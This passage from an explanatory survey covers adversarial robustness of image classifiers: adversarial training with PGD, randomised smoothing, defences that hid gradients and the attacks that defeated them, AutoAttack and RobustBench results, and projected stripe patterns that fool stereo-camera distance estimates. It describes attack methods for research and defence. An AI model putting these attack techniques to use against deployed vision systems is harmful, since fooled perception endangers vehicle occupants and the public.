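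One way around this is to learn the set from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that first trains a model of a natural change, such as snowfall, and then trains the classifier on the hardest versions of each image that this model produces. When both models learned only from images at the two mildest of six levels of difficulty, the resulting classifiers did better than ordinary ones on the four harder levels, and their advantage grew as the images got harder. Training on worst cases, as adversarial training does, can therefore help with a natural shift, provided that someone knows which shift to expect and has pictures of it.

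## Why a well-documented weakness has not been removed

Training on worst-case inputs is the most successful known defense against adversarial examples. An undefended CIFAR-10 network typically has a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255, and the best defended one reaches about 74%. Raising that figure further has been very hard, and the gains so far have required a lot of computation.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

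Mądry and colleagues stated the goal in 2017 as

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. For CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity cap of 8/255, each round of training went as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the cap.
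2. Run seven steps of PGD, each changing pixel values by 2/255, to raise the loss.
3. Keep the original labels and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.

The attack has to start afresh for every batch, because the network it targets has just changed.

Step 3 may not use the right gradient, because it leaves out how the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this omission for smooth functions. The loss is already at its peak at the worst perturbation, so a slight shift in the perturbation makes almost no difference. But ReLU networks are not smooth, and the theorem requires the exact maximum, while PGD finds only an approximate one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems, but the loss on adversarial examples still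 fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training that used less computation did not work as well. Networks trained at a large ε with the fast gradient sign method learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that method produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well from ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore made their network's layers ten times as wide.

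With ordinary training, the wide network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% correctly, and its accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 56.1% under the fast method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, a different network was 89.3% accurate at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attack tested, but its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that limit. Mądry and colleagues hoped that robust networks "may be within current reach".

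The weakness remains partly because adversarial training requires so much computation. The usual method for CIFAR-10 now runs ten attack steps per batch, which makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

### A guarantee from random noise

A classifier that withstands projected gradient descent (PGD) may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Randomised smoothing, the main method with a guarantee for large networks, rules out every attack within a certain distance of the original image. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known version in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label.

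Suppose the ordinary classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then outputs A for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the link between noise and nearby errors again, used in the other direction. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one. The worst possible classifier has all its errors beyond a flat plane that the attacker moves straight towards. Even then, the share labelled A falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above half until r reaches R. Nothing in the argument depends on how the classifier works.

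The guaranteed distances are short, however. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each 8-bit pixel value by 2.7 steps. Over an image in the usual ImageNet format, it changes each value by about 0.4 of a step. An attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74. Guaranteeing that distance at p = 99% requires σ = 0.75, and few classifiers could still give 99% of the copies the same label under such heavy noise.

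It is also impossible to measure p exactly. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, we can be 99.9% sure only that p is above 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ however good the classifier is. Even this small certificate requires classifying all 100,000 copies. It also guarantees only that the label is stable, so if A is wrong, the smoothed classifier keeps giving the wrong answer.

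### Defences that hid the gradient

Most published defences had no such guarantee, and many failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three co-authors defeated thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against tailored attacks.

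A useless defence can pass a test. Suppose a defence multiplies all of a trained network's class scores by 1,000. The labels don't change, so the network has the same adversarial examples as before. But its confidence is now so close to 100% that a computer rounds both the loss on a correctly labelled image and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so it stays where it started and finds no adversarial example. An attacker who knows about the scaling can undo it by dividing the scores by 1,000.

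Real defences hid the gradient in less obvious ways. Some rounded pixel values before classifying the image, which made the gradient zero almost everywhere. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time it was calculated. Others ran a long optimisation on the image first, which made the gradient hard to compute.

Sometimes a defence looked effective only because the test was weak. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.7 (ε = 0.7). An attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers had tested their defence only against the fast gradient sign method.

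Even a good attack can fail because of the software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and scored each by how close it came to the best result from any of them, across all perturbation sizes. APGD, an improved form of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one code library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Reliable tests also matter legally now, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

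### A common test

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein responded to the unreliable tests in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Some are versions of PGD, and one of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by 1,000. Another of the four attacks needs no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

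*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It generally admits only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop during classification. The paper argues that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof, as randomised smoothing does. In its demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, a 2019 network had 58% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

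A fixed test invites designers to build defences that beat only that test. RobustBench therefore also welcomes outside attacks tailored to a particular defence.

The table gives the most robust networks among those that RobustBench distributes. All caps use the L-infinity norm.

| Best by the end of | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | ImageNet, ε = 4/255: robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
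|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 29.22% | 62.56% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 38.14% | 68.46% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 47.60% | 73.76% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 59.68% | 78.62% |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 0.00% | 94.78% | 0.00% | 76.52% |

The 2024 figures were still the best on this list in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. It gives higher records of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, at the same caps, for networks modified with a method called MeanSparse. RobustBench lists those networks at 73.10% and 58.92%, possibly because it adopts a lower score when an outside test finds one. The lower figures are safer to use because a stronger attack can only reduce an estimate of robust accuracy.

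Networks have become more robust, particularly on ImageNet, where robust accuracy doubled in five years. But the best ones still fail on about one in four CIFAR-10 images and two in five ImageNet images when the images are changed in ways that are usually hard to see.

### More computing power, and a ceiling

One might expect the rest of the gap to close with larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

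loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The formula indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% at ε = 8/255, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights. A larger network trained on 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them synthetic, set the record of 73.71%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

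The researchers forecast that even with perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. That is about a billion times the computation they used in their largest training runs, so the exact number is not very reliable. It is much safer to conclude that larger training runs alone will not solve the problem with any realistic amount of computation.

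Some attacked images no longer fit their labels, which partly explains why there would be a ceiling at 90%. The record network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, then tried to label those images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed what their label said. Some had become unclear. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label because the attack had made the image look like another class.

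If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average score on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the sample was only three people, all from the team that made the forecast. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

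Flaws in the test explain only part of the shortfall. Leaving out the 727 spoiled images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. That leaves a gap of about 17 points on images that people can still read.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same design. For about half of the models, no figure for the same design existed, so he used a similar design. The last column excludes these approximate matches.

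| Test | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |

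The averages include many old models. The ten most robust models score higher, but their average accuracy on ImageNet is still 13 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which scores 91.0%. Robustness accounts for only part of this gap, because the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs and often far more training data. But a company that chose a robust model over the best ordinary one would still lose about 13 points of accuracy.

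If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, a robust network should lose some accuracy on unaltered images, because it has to give up patterns that help predict the label. It isn't clear how much of this loss is unavoidable. One entry on RobustBench combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is four points below the record, but it is slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the undefended network in the same list.

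The robustness gained through these tradeoffs is narrow. Robustness to small perturbations seldom carries over to natural shifts. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, robust classifiers still divided up images differently from people. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently accept a far larger space of images than natural photographs fill.

### The dispute over progress

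Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper mainly about language models, take the record on images as a warning. They write that the problem of small, norm-bounded perturbations remains "largely unsolved" after a decade of work, and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. This problem was supposed to be the easy case, because the attacker's limits were exact, success was simple to count and gradients gave strong automatic attacks. They expect even less progress in defending language models, where nobody can define the attacker's limits or measure success as precisely.

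It is fair to call progress on images "slow", but not to say there has been none. The paper's full title applies "no progress" only to work on language models. Rando and colleagues don't conclude that the norm cap was a mistake, and they want more research on narrow, well-defined problems of this kind because claims about them can at least be checked.

Other researchers think worst-case accuracy is often the wrong thing to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, argue for probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier still gives the correct label after a random perturbation:

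PR(x) = E[ 1( f(x + δ) = y ) ], with δ drawn at random from the permitted perturbations.

If, for every image, one in 10,000 permitted perturbations fools a network, the network's robust accuracy is 0% but its probabilistic robustness is 99.99%. Engineers in other fields accept small residual risks, and Zhang and colleagues say many applications only need to keep the risk below a threshold.

Scoring a classifier on random perturbations is reasonable when nobody is choosing the perturbation. It gives little assurance against an attacker, who can use gradients to find the one bad perturbation in 10,000. The score also depends on the distribution the perturbations are drawn from, and nobody knows the right one for a camera in use. Rando and colleagues make a related point about language models, that fewer failures on average may not mean any improvement in the worst case.

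The choice of measure often does not change which training method does best. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually beat the methods designed for probabilistic robustness on both measures, with little or no extra computation. The specialised methods were more accurate on unaltered images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, so a developer concerned only about accidental errors might prefer them, but they protected less well against deliberate attacks.

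### Vision systems in use

Much less is known about deployed systems than about benchmarks. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews covered all kinds of machine learning, not just vision, and the figure does not measure how often systems are attacked.

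Laboratory demonstrations are easier to find. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes one from September, on vehicles and robots that judge distance with a pair of cameras. Such a system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways from one to the other. The nearer the point, the larger the shift:

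distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift.

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 30 cm apart, a point 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their pictures. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. It then measures a shift of 25 or 15 pixels and puts the object 12 or 20 metres away.

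The Florida researchers, led by Sara Rampazzi, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made the perception system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern could cause this error if it was well placed. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

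This error is related to adversarial examples but isn't one. The output is a distance instead of a label, the pattern is visible, and the error can occur without a learned model. It can also occur without an attacker, because fences have stripes too. Because the cause is known, the team could address it directly instead of only training the AI models on more examples. They changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and they also modified the AI models. Nobody has found such a specific cause for the errors of image classifiers.

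The striped patterns, the stickers on stop signs and the 3D-printed turtle were all tests set up by researchers. They show that a failure is possible, but not whether anyone has exploited it or how often it happens by accident. The image spam of 2006 and 2007 was a real campaign, but its senders used noise that anyone could see. Few incidents with subtler changes have been recorded, which is only weak evidence that they are rare, because investigators may be unable to tell a deliberate perturbation from an ordinary mistake when a car brakes for no apparent reason or a filter lets a picture through.
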